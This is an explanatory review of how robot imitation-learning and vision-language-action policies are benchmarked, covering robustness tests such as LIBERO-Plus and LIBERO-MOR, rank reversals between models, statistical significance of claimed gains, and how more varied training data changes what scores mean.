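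Pretraining followed by the ten demonstrations gave better results than the ten demonstrations alone for 12 of the 15 variants. The gain was large for GR00T and XSkill. For π₀.₅ and ACT, nearly all of the performance came from the ten demonstrations, and for RDT-1B pretraining made the results worse. On the real robot, pretraining raised XSkill's success from 28 to 49 per cent and ACT's from 22 to 35. These gains are useful to anyone who has to teach a robot a new job, but they show that the models learn quickly from robot demonstrations of that job, not that they can infer its purpose from a video.

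#### Whether the video matters

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models depended on the video. They kept the simulated scene but showed the models a video of a different, broadly similar task, then measured how often the robot still did the original one. That rate fell from 81 to 31 per cent for ACT, from 79 to 31 for XSkill, from 73 to 15 for π₀.₅ and from 67 to 3 for Diffusion Policy.

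The models clearly used the video or its description, although ACT and XSkill could often do the task without the right one, presumably because the scene was enough to identify the task. But these tasks were from the training set, so a model could have used the video only to identify which familiar task to perform, much as the small LIBERO policy used a task number.

The benchmark has other limits, some of which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It has only one substitution per level, so it can't show whether a robot that copes with a tap would also cope with a jug. The simulated scenes depend on a limited set of objects and on movements from a motion planner. None of the models was designed to infer a person's purpose from a video, so their scores don't show how well a method built for that task would do.

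### Building in what a tool is for

*MimicFunc* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can use a new tool after a single video of a person using a different one. It locates three points on the demonstrated tool: where the hand holds it, where it acts on the target (such as the spout of a teapot), and its centre. It then finds the corresponding points on the new tool and calculates a movement that takes the new tool's acting point along a similar path relative to the target. A vision–language model checks whether the planned position makes sense, and the system adjusts it if not.

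The researchers tested pouring, cutting, scooping, brushing and pounding on a real robot. When only the positions of the familiar tool and target changed, their system and three earlier ones all succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. With new tools, their system succeeded in 79.5 per cent of trials, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best earlier system.

Imitation from one demonstration can therefore produce different movements for a different tool. But Tang and colleagues built in the assumption that the acting point and its path relative to the target matter most, so the robot did not have to learn this from the video. It also received a written description naming the tool, the target and the function, such as using a mug to pour something into a bowl.

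## How the comparison between methods changes

Suppose the household robot's owner is choosing between two policies that score 95 and 85 per cent in the demonstration kitchen. A new kitchen will probably lower both scores. If they fall by similar amounts, the owner can still use the original test to pick the better policy. But if one falls much more than the other, the owner may choose the worse policy, and a researcher who relies on the same test may spend years improving the wrong algorithm.

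### Two reversals

In MAGICAL, GAIL scored higher than BC in the demonstration setting but lower when Toyer and colleagues changed the colours.

LIBERO-Plus tested ten policies, including π₀-fast, a variant of π₀ that outputs its actions as a series of discrete symbols. π₀-fast ranked eighth on standard LIBERO, with a success rate of 85.5 per cent, but came first when Fei and colleagues moved the outside camera, with 66.4 per cent. They credit the varied training data behind π₀ and π₀-fast for the robustness of both models. That can't fully explain the camera result, because π₀ fell from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent in the same test.

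### LIBERO-MOR

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, made a broader comparison. They took seven VLA models that could already do the LIBERO tasks and disturbed them in 22 ways, one at a time:

- ten disturbances affected the camera images, such as blur, shadow, compression or a patch hiding part of the view;
- four affected the instruction, such as typing errors or extra clauses about something else;
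- three affected proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper position;
- three affected the actions, which arrived late, inaccurately or not at all;
- two affected the scene, by adding objects or changing the objects' weight and friction.

Each of the 22 disturbances had three levels of severity. At every level, each model attempted LIBERO's 40 tasks from five starting states, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs per model. Each model also completed 200 undisturbed runs from the same starting states, which brought the total for all seven models to 93,800 runs.

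| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50% |

AVA-VLA was a point ahead of CogACT in the undisturbed runs and almost nine points behind in the disturbed ones. CogACT also led in each of the five groups of disturbances. About a third of its overall lead came from one disturbance, which added extra clauses to the instruction. With these clauses at the middle level of severity, CogACT succeeded 65.5 per cent of the time and AVA-VLA 1.5 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT had the same weakness, and one extra clause cut its success rate to 0.5 per cent.

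UniVLA scored 16 points lower than AVA-VLA without disturbances, but it scored higher when the disturbance affected the instruction (46.0 to 43.8 per cent) or proprioception (44.0 to 39.8 per cent).

#### Different winners for different faults

π₀.₅ had the best overall score, but its advantage over TBD-VLA depended on what went wrong.

| Disturbance | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
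| Motion blur | π₀.₅ | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Missing proprioception | π₀.₅ | 69.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Missing proprioception | TBD-VLA | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |

At the mild level, the two models were nearly equal on both faults. At the strong level, TBD-VLA scored 64 points higher than π₀.₅ on the camera fault and 70 points lower on the joint-sensor fault. TBD-VLA is therefore the better choice for a robot with a shaky camera, and π₀.₅ for one with unreliable joint sensors.

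The overall score gives every disturbance equal weight, so the ten that affect images account for nearly half of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a user with frequent communication delays might want a different weighting. Giving the five groups equal weight instead does not change the ranking of the seven models.

Hiding part of the view and delaying actions lowered every model's score without separating the models much. With part of the view hidden, the models kept 23 to 44 per cent of their undisturbed success, averaged over the three levels, and with delayed actions they kept 42 to 59 per cent.

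#### A puzzle in the mild tests

The size of the drops should be interpreted with some caution. The mildest compression setting saved images as JPEGs at quality 90, a change most people would struggle to notice. It lowered the scores of π₀.₅ and OpenVLA-OFT by 22.5 points each, and those of four other models by 28.5 to 34 points. π₀.₅ scored no higher than 76 per cent on any of the 22 disturbances at their mildest. Yet it scored 93 per cent with five extra objects in the scene, compared with 75.5 per cent with one.

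The disturbances alone seem unlikely to have produced this pattern. Some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs may have lowered the scores, although Chen and colleagues say that both used the same protocol. Such a difference would affect the size of the drops more than the order of the models, because the order depends only on the disturbed runs. It could still change the order if it lowered some models' scores more than others'.

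### How much of the order survives

Reversals are easy to find in a large table, so a few examples don't show whether the standard order is generally unreliable. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the whole order. For n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ],

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the order stays the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

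For LIBERO-MOR, GR00T and AVA-VLA each have a rank of 3.5 because they tied for third place in the undisturbed runs.

| Model | Rank, undisturbed | Rank, disturbed | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TBD-VLA | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| AVA-VLA | 3.5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| CogACT | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| UniVLA | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6.5, so ρ = 1 − 39/336, or about 0.88. The order in the undisturbed test was therefore close to the overall order, although AVA-VLA and CogACT swapped places. The match was weaker for most individual kinds of fault. The same calculation gives 0.88 for changes to the scene, 0.79 for actions, 0.62 for images, and 0.47 for both instructions and proprioception.

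The order in LIBERO-Plus changed more. These are the ranks of its ten models on the standard test and on the two changes that lowered scores most:

| Model | Standard | Camera | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| UniVLA | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| π₀ | 6 | 6 | 9 |
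| Nora | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| π₀-fast | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| WorldVLA | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| OpenVLA | 10 | 9 | 10 |

For the camera, the squared differences add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/990 = 0.59. For the robot's starting pose, they add up to 84, so ρ is 0.49. The other correlations with the standard order are 0.56 for noise, 0.82 for layout, 0.85 for background, 0.87 for light and 0.95 for language.

The camera and robot-start tests give similar correlations, but they changed the ranking in different ways. In the camera test, π₀-fast accounts for 49 of the 68 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, the correlation for the remaining nine models rises to 0.90, so the camera test moved one model a long way and mostly preserved the order of the others. Leaving π₀-fast out of the robot-start calculation lowers the correlation to 0.37, because that test changed the ranks of most models.

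All these figures are rough. With ten models, two unrelated orders would give a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in 20, so 0.59 and 0.49 are compatible with no relation at all, though also with quite a strong one. Half of the models belong to the OpenVLA family, which reduces the independent evidence. The top three standard scores were 97.6, 97.5 and 97.1 per cent, so repeating the standard test might have put those models in a different order.

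A high correlation isn't always reassuring either. The language test ranked the methods in almost exactly the same order as the standard test, but for a policy that ignores the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT often did, the language test just repeats the standard one.

#### A benchmark where the order held

In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested four VLA models on 26 simulated tasks for a mobile two-armed robot. They trained all four on the same 6,600 demonstrations with the same recipe, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between models trained in different ways. The test used backgrounds, objects and wordings absent from the training data.

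| Model | Training conditions | Unseen objects | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 44.9% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| π₀ | 41.3% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 33.1% | 20.8% | 27.6% |
| X-VLA | 28.3% | 22.7% | 24.7% |

The methods ranked in the same order in the full test as under training conditions. With unseen objects, the bottom two switched places, but the gap between them was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of X-VLA. The training data already included varied backgrounds, objects and instructions, so the test differed less from what these models had seen in training than a new camera angle did for the models in LIBERO-Plus.

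The type of task affected the ranking of the methods more than the change of setting did. π₀ led on tasks that needed precision of less than a centimetre, with 21.7 per cent against 5.0 to 11.3 per cent for the others. π₀.₅ led on tasks that allowed errors of ten centimetres or more, with 51.9 per cent.

#### Scores near zero

Some varied tests are too hard to show which method is closest to solving a problem, although they can show that the problem is unsolved. In Labyrinth's main experiment, no method solved more than 5 per cent of the new mazes, so the small differences between methods mean little. The bottom four models in the LIBERO-Plus camera test scored between 0.3 and 4.3 per cent, so their order is very weak evidence of which would cope best with a smaller camera movement.

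### Inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour

Researchers draw conclusions about whole families of methods as well as particular models. One long-standing argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that a goal should transfer better than a set of movements. If the robot has learned that the mug belongs in the sink, it can plan a new route when someone moves a cupboard.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same demonstrations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, focus on a kind of ambiguity called *shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the true reward r with

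r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ measures closeness to the sink, the robot earns a bonus for approaching it and loses the bonus for backing away. Over a long run, the extra terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot's actions don't change this amount, so the best policy stays the same and we can't tell from the demonstrations which reward the demonstrator had in mind.

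In a new environment, the two rewards can differ. Suppose the learner has stored the bonus as a reward for turning left at the doorway, because left used to lead towards the sink. If a wall now blocks that route, the robot still earns the bonus for turning left and may never find the way round on the right.

#### When the reward can be recovered

Fu and colleagues tried to separate the goal from such bonuses. Their method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), resembles GAIL but gives the classifier a particular form:

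D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a | s) ], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In this version, D is high for the demonstrator's behaviour. The function g is the estimated reward, while h is meant to absorb the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it can't contain a bonus for turning left.

Training to the optimum makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant, which has no effect on the best policy, provided that the true reward itself depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and chains of linked states connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if the robot could reach either of them in one step from some third state. Fu and colleagues also proved, as a converse, that a learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state.

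Without the restriction on g, the ideal f is log π\*(a | s), the log-probability that the demonstrator would choose that action. If f is used as the reward in training, the robot is rewarded for copying the demonstrator.

The guarantee covers new dynamics, but not states missing from the original environment. AIRL may therefore help a robot get past a new wall without determining which blocks its owner cares about.

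#### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random decision processes with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the dynamics changed. The version whose reward could depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random.

They then used two simulated control tasks. In a maze, the demonstrator went round a wall on the left, but at test time the way through was on the right. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The second task was the walking "ant" with two of its legs shrunk and disabled, for which these are the average scores:

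| Method | Normal ant | Two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,358.7 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089.3 | 130.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 |

AIRL was the worse of the two methods on the normal ant but the better one on the disabled ant. The disabled ant trained with AIRL turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, a movement it could not have copied because the demonstrator ran sideways. It still scored only about 41 per cent as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

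The comparison between AIRL and GAIL is uneven because AIRL used its learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment, while GAIL's old policy was used without retraining. Retraining can't explain the whole difference, though, because the action-dependent version of AIRL also retrained and still failed to move the disabled ant forwards. A household robot that learned as AIRL does would need to retrain safely in each new kitchen, and might break things in the process.

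*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the practice stage as a separate problem. It examines which reinforcement learning algorithms work well with a transferable reward, and proposes a hybrid framework that aims to solve the original task and find an effective way to train in the new environment.

### Behavioural cloning and offline reinforcement learning

*Offline reinforcement learning*, like behavioural cloning (BC), learns from a fixed set of recordings, without trial and error. The recordings include rewards, so the learner can estimate which actions lead to high rewards later on. In principle, it can do better than the people or programs in the recordings by imitating their good decisions and avoiding their bad ones, whereas BC copies both.

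In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested whether this advantage holds when the environment changes. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. For each game, they trained the methods on recordings from 200 levels, tuned them on 50 others and tested them on 100 more. They compared BC with three offline reinforcement learning methods (BCQ, CQL and IQL) and two transformer-based methods.

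With recordings of expert play, behavioural cloning (BC) did best on both the training levels and the new ones, which is unsurprising because the recordings contain few bad decisions to avoid. The researchers then mixed in an equal amount of recordings from a player half as good. This should have favoured offline reinforcement learning, but BC still did best on the new levels.

Offline reinforcement learning matched or beat BC on most of the games when the methods were trained and tested on a single level, using a similar mixture of good and mediocre play. This agrees with earlier studies and makes it less likely that faulty implementations explain the result on new levels. A researcher who tested on only one level could reasonably have recommended offline reinforcement learning, even though BC did better on new levels.

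Offline reinforcement learning seems to have had trouble learning from many levels at once, and this, rather than worse generalisation, may mostly explain why it scored lower than BC on new levels. BC also beat the other methods on the 200 training levels, and Mediratta and colleagues found that the average gap between training and test scores was similar for all of them.

The methods ranked in the same order on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where a program has to find and buy a product that matches a written description. After training on 452 human recordings, BC had a higher score and success rate on new instructions than CQL and BCQ.

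BC's lead depends on which methods it is compared with. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains an agent inside a learned simulation of the game, focusing on the most informative simulated situations. The agent outperformed existing offline reinforcement learning algorithms on unseen levels of seven Procgen games. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises on the real training levels, also beat every offline method that Mediratta and colleagues tried.

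### Fine-tuning by imitation or by trial and error

Researchers usually adapt a VLA model to a new task by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means more behavioural cloning on demonstrations of that task. The alternative is to let the robot try the task, normally in simulation, and reward it for succeeding.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning on three kinds of change. Reinforcement learning did substantially better when the change affected how the robot had to carry out the task, and moderately better when it affected the meaning of the task. With purely visual changes, they performed about equally. Among the reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, a standard method that limits how far the policy can move in each update, worked better than DPO and GRPO, two methods from language model training.

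This pattern fits how the methods learn. A robot that practises will knock things over and approach them from odd angles, so it learns what to do in states the demonstrator never visited. But practice doesn't necessarily expose it to new visual surroundings, such as different wallpaper. Supervised fine-tuning includes no such practice, so the robot's errors can compound.

However, practice doesn't automatically make a model robust. RIPT-VLA, one of the ten models in LIBERO-Plus, is OpenVLA-OFT with extra reinforcement learning, yet it scored within three percentage points of the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT under each of the seven changes. When the robot's starting pose changed, where one might have expected practice to help most, the two scored 36.7 and 37.2 per cent. The situations a robot encounters during practice probably matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

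*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that PPO gave OpenVLA better generalisation in meaning and execution, but stresses that PPO training is much more expensive, so it studies a hybrid of the two approaches. The advantage of reinforcement learning also does not show that it is better at inferring what a demonstrator wanted, because somebody has to specify what counts as success.

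### Whether a reported gain is real

A difference between two scores may also be luck. Jiang and colleagues examined papers that claimed a new best result on a benchmark and asked whether the published averages were enough to show a statistically significant improvement.

Their method compares the old and new policies run by run, from the same starting states. A run in which both succeed or both fail says nothing about which is better. Let a benchmark have T tasks with S runs each. For task t, let s_t be the number of runs in which the two policies had different outcomes, and let d_t be the new policy's wins among those runs minus its losses. The test statistic is

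Z = Σd_t / √( [S/(S − 1)] × Σ( s_t − d_t²/S ) ).

The numerator is the new policy's lead in successful runs. The denominator measures how much that lead would vary by chance and grows with the number of disagreements. The improvement is significant at the 5 per cent level if Z is above 1.645.

A LIBERO suite has ten tasks with 50 runs each, or 500 runs in total. Suppose the old policy scores 97.0 per cent and the new one 98.0, so the new policy has succeeded five more times. This could come about in several ways, including these two:

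| | Wins for the new policy | Losses | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5, in five different tasks | 0 | 2.24 |
| Case 2 | 15 | 10 | 0.99 |

In the first case, the new policy succeeds wherever the old one did and corrects five of its failures. The denominator is √5, and the gain is significant. In the second, the new policy corrects all 15 of the old one's failures but fails in ten runs where the old one succeeded. The calculation assumes that the new policy comes out one run ahead in five of the tasks and level in the other five. The lead is the same, but chance could explain it much more easily because the policies disagree on 25 runs. A reader who sees only 97.0 and 98.0 per cent can't tell which case applies.

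Jiang and colleagues worked out when a difference can be judged significant from the averages alone. In this example, a lead of one or two runs is never significant, while a lead of eight or more, which means a score of at least 98.6 per cent, always is. A lead of three to seven is inconclusive without the results of individual runs.

Under these limits, only 19.8 per cent of published claims to a record on LIBERO were provably significant. The figure was 19.7 per cent for SimplerEnv, 53.3 per cent for RoboCasa and 73.7 per cent for RoboTwin 2.0. The figures for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are higher partly because these benchmarks have fewer published results and their scores are further apart.

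The published averages are too coarse to confirm four out of five LIBERO records, though many of these may be real improvements. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks require researchers to report the outcome of every run, which would let anyone do the paired test and detect much smaller improvements.

A significant result can also mislead if the researchers chose the new policy by its score on the same runs, because the test assumes they did not. Choosing that way raised the LIBERO average of Jiang and colleagues' small probe by 2.5 points, more than the 1.6 points that guarantee significance in the example.

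A new policy can also gain or lose a few runs against a published score just because it ran on a different computer. In one experiment, OpenVLA-OFT ran on ten LIBERO tasks with two different processors, while the policy, the starting states and the type of graphics card stayed the same. The simulated states diverged in all ten tasks, and in five of them the differences grew enough to change the images and the robot's actions. In one task, a tiny discrepancy at the first step reached the images at step 54 and the actions at step 58. Sometimes these differences changed whether the run succeeded.

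The same test helps interpret the change in ranking between AVA-VLA and CogACT in LIBERO-MOR. AVA-VLA led by one point in the undisturbed test, with 190 successes against 188 and five runs per task. By Jiang and colleagues' rule, a two-run lead can't be significant there, so the undisturbed test did not establish that AVA-VLA was better. In the disturbed test, CogACT led by more than 1,100 runs out of 13,200, far more than chance would produce if the runs were independent. However, the same 200 starting states appear 66 times each, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of runs suggests.

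## Training on more varied data, and what a good score then shows

The household robot's owner could record fifty demonstrations in each of thirty borrowed kitchens, instead of fifty in just one. Rules such as "drive to this spot" would then no longer fit the recordings. If narrow data cause the failures on varied tests, more varied data should fix them, and there is good evidence that they help a great deal. But more varied training data also change what a test score means, because a test shows how well a policy performs in unfamiliar conditions only if the training data didn't include those conditions.

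### Many places, few demonstrations in each

The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They studied two tasks in detail. In one, a robot arm pours water from a bottle into a mug before putting the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse, facing forward, on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which they could carry from place to place without a robot. The researchers trained diffusion policies on different portions of the data and tested them on a real arm.

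The researchers ran the experiment with 32 objects in one environment, with one object in 32 environments, and with 32 environments that each had their own object. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair, and trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these. They also varied the share of the demonstrations used. They always tested the policies on new objects, new environments or both. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task and divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect run scored 1.

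Policies trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 on new objects of the same kind, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9. New environments were harder, and at first each added training environment helped less than an added object.

Lin and colleagues fitted the results with a power law,

Y = βX^α,

where X is the number of objects, environments or environment–object pairs, Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, and α is negative. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored about 0.93, so the forecast implies that halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many places. It also extends a line through six points to 37 times the largest dataset. And the formula assumes that enough data would eventually remove every failure, because six points were too few to estimate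 a floor.

Performance followed no such law as the number of demonstrations grew. It levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, or about 400 in total with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Adding more objects in each place helped when there were few places but made almost no difference with 16 places.

A simple model shows why repetition in one place runs out of value. Suppose a learner just averaged what it saw in M places, with K demonstrations in each. The variance of its average would be

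V = A/M + B/(MK),

where A measures how much the places differ from one another and B how much demonstrations differ within a place. Let A and B both be 1. With 32 places, going from one demonstration per place to 50 cuts V from 0.063 to 0.032. Another 50 per place leave it at 0.032, while doubling the number of places cuts it to 0.016. A neural network does something more complicated than averaging, but it too can learn how kitchens differ only by seeing different kitchens. The bound that Ren and colleagues derived has the same feature, since it counts environments and not demonstrations.

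Lin and colleagues then tried their recipe of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded 85 to 92.5 per cent of the time in eight new environments with new objects. These were diffusion policies, like the one that only followed recorded paths in the cup experiment, so the tendency to memorise depends heavily on the data.

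The scores depended on the image encoder as well as on varied demonstrations. On the pouring task, the policy scored 0.90 with a large encoder that was pretrained on other images and trained further during the robot training, 0.66 with a smaller pretrained encoder, and 0.03 with the large encoder starting from random weights. Each policy also had only one task, so it could not use the scenery to infer which task the person wanted, as a policy can when its dataset combines several laboratories.

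### New examples and new kinds of object

In this experiment, a new object was a different bottle or a different mouse. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a harder test on real two-armed robots. The policies were VLA models trained on a year of recordings from a fleet of such robots, with varied skills and objects. The researchers took five tasks and changed the scenes along four separate axes:

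- *Background:* they added a red, green or blue cloth.
- *Small distractor:* they added a soft toy of about 8 to 10 centimetres.
- *Large distractor:* they added a soft toy of about 25 to 30 centimetres.
- *Object:* they added an object that the policies had never trained with, such as a toy elephant or a kitchen brush, and told the robot to handle that object instead of the usual one.

The policy that did best in ordinary scenes was affected least by the distractors, more by the cloth, and most by the new object. All five policies compared had low success rates with new objects.

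This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that new objects were easier than new environments. A policy that has poured from 32 bottles can treat the next one as another bottle, while a robot that has only moved bananas and grapes has to connect the word "brush" to something it has never handled. The DeepMind test also left the usual object on the table, where it could draw the robot away from the new one. The researchers used a video-generating model to predict what would happen in the same scenes, and in many of the predicted failures the robot went for the familiar object. In one, it approached the banana when the instruction named the pink brush.

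A year of varied data had therefore not solved the problem of new kinds of object. However, each task had only one new object, so a few awkward shapes could account for some of the difficulty.

### Retraining on the changes in the test

Engineers can also add variety in simulation, where altering a scene takes almost no effort. After finding that policies did badly on LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's original recordings in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. This gave them more than 20,000 new training examples. They then continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT that could already perform the tasks in all four LIBERO suites.

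The new data covered most kinds of change in the benchmark, but not new starting poses for the arm or moved targets. Fei and colleagues left out moved targets because automatically generated movements were unreliable.

| Change | In the new training data? | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
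| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
| Light | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| Layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Language | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Robot start | No | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |
| All | | 67.9% | 79.5% | 36% |

The camera problem nearly disappeared, and it accounts for about half of the overall gain. The arm's starting pose improved least in proportion, although it had the most room for improvement. Some of the benefit did carry over to this missing axis, but the policy still failed in about 70 per cent of those tests. (Fei and colleagues compared the result with the policy they started from, not with one that had equally long extra training on ordinary scenes, so the extra training itself may have contributed.)

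Fei and colleagues describe this as robustness to "unseen environmental variations". That is partly right, because they kept the test's textures out of the training data and used different noise settings. But the training cameras were only about 5 degrees from the test cameras, and the policy had been trained on thousands of altered views. A score of 92.8 per cent is good evidence that the policy can handle another camera angle in that range. It is much weaker evidence about changes absent from the training data, for which the robot-start result is a better guide.

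This resembles the result in MAGICAL, where small image shifts during training protected policies against small shifts in the test but not against large ones. It is a good outcome for an owner who is only worried about a badly placed camera, but the improved total is misleading when people treat it as a measure of overall generalisation.

Libra-VLA also scored 79.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, but it trained only on standard LIBERO, whereas the other policy had trained with most of the benchmark's changes. A list of the highest scores would therefore mix two different achievements unless it separated policies by their training data.

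Researchers will probably be more tempted to train on the changes that LIBERO-Plus tests as it becomes a routine benchmark. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *LoopVLA* to evaluate a model with 45 per cent fewer parameters. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added it to their evaluation in *See What Matters* in response to reviewers.

### Recording demonstrations beside the test

SimplerEnv shows how much the choice of data alone can raise a score. Policies usually learn from recordings of a real arm and are then tested in the simulator, so a high score looks like evidence that they can generalise from real recordings to simulation.

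Jiang and colleagues avoided the gap entirely with the small policies they trained inside the simulator. They generated 120 scripted demonstrations per task, five for each of its 24 starting states, with the objects in almost the same places and turned by no more than 15 degrees. Each task had its own policy, with 22 million parameters and no previous training on robot data.

| Task | Successful runs out of 24 |
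|---|---|
| Stack the blocks | 24 |
| Carrot | 23 |
| Spoon | 21 |
| Eggplant | 23 |

Together, the four policies scored 94.8 per cent, one run short of the 95.8 per cent for X-VLA, a single, broadly trained model with 900 million parameters. The somewhat larger probe of the same simple design had scored zero after training on the usual real-world recordings, so the improvement came from using training data closer to the test.

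Jiang and colleagues adjusted their demonstration generator until it produced a high-scoring policy, so 94.8 per cent is a biased estimate of how well such policies do. Their aim was to show that the score was possible, which takes only one example. This does not mean that X-VLA got its score in the same way. A reader could not tell from the two scores alone which policy had generalised to conditions missing from its training data and which had been trained on similar conditions.

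They suggest that a benchmark should either restrict the training data or make researchers report how similar their data are to the test. They also argue that a test should be difficult because its objects and scenes vary widely, not because the training data happen to differ from it, since anyone can collect more similar data.

### Tests that keep a gap

EBench and X2Real, two simulation benchmarks from 2026, supply their own demonstrations and keep the conditions of those demonstrations apart from the test.

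#### EBench

Gao and colleagues report a *retention ratio* for EBench. They divide the success rate in the full test, which has unseen backgrounds, objects and wordings, by the success rate under training conditions. The ratio was 0.91 for π₀.₅, 0.87 for X-VLA, and 0.83 for both π₀ and InternVLA-A1.

These ratios are high partly because the training data varied in the same ways as the test conditions, so the test measures whether a policy can handle new examples of the kinds of change it was trained on. Combining all three changes lowered success to between 19 and 38 per cent, compared with 29 to 42 per cent when only the background or the wording changed. The differences between the ratios are also uncertain, since the score under training conditions comes from only 130 episodes, repeated three times.

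EBench provides some support for the view that broad data help. Gao and colleagues trained three of the models from random weights on the benchmark's demonstrations alone and compared them with the versions that had previous training:

| Model | Without previous training | With previous training |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 15.9% | 41.0% |
| π₀ | 24.8% | 34.4% |
| X-VLA | 15.7% | 24.7% |

On LIBERO, by contrast, a π₀-style model trained from random weights scored 95.7 per cent, slightly more than the 94.1 per cent for π₀ with previous training. This comparison is less clean because the two models used different vision–language components. But if previous training adds 9 to 25 points on EBench and has no visible benefit on LIBERO, then LIBERO is a poor test of its benefits. Even with previous training, the best model failed in most EBench episodes.

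#### X2Real

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes a wider gap between training and test conditions. The demonstrations all come from a simulated green-screen booth with limited variation, while the test can change the scene's appearance, the objects, the instructions and, in some tasks, the gripper, cameras and table height. The company fine-tuned four policies on the same demonstrations and scored each under both familiar and new conditions.

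| Policy | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall-oss-preview | 53.9% | 34.3% | 64% |
| π₀.₅ | 26.1% | 16.1% | 62% |
| DreamZero | 4.9% | 3.5% | 71% |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 78% |

The worst policy kept the largest share of its success because its success rate was so low to begin with. A retention ratio should therefore appear alongside the two scores used to calculate it. The ratio also depends on the test as well as the policy, since π₀.₅ kept 91 per cent of its success in EBench but 62 per cent in this test.

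The best policy, wall-oss-preview, is X Square Robot's own. Its average combines very different results across tasks. It put fruit in a basket 97.5 per cent of the time under familiar conditions and 87.5 per cent under new ones, but its success rate for putting a cup on a plate fell from 90 per cent to zero. When the instruction included a negation, it succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the familiar version of the task.

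The amount of change also varied by type of task, which complicates comparisons between them:

| Tasks | What the test changed | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | Appearance, task and robot | 88.9% | 50.7% |
| Visual reasoning | Appearance and task | 47.9% | 25.0% |
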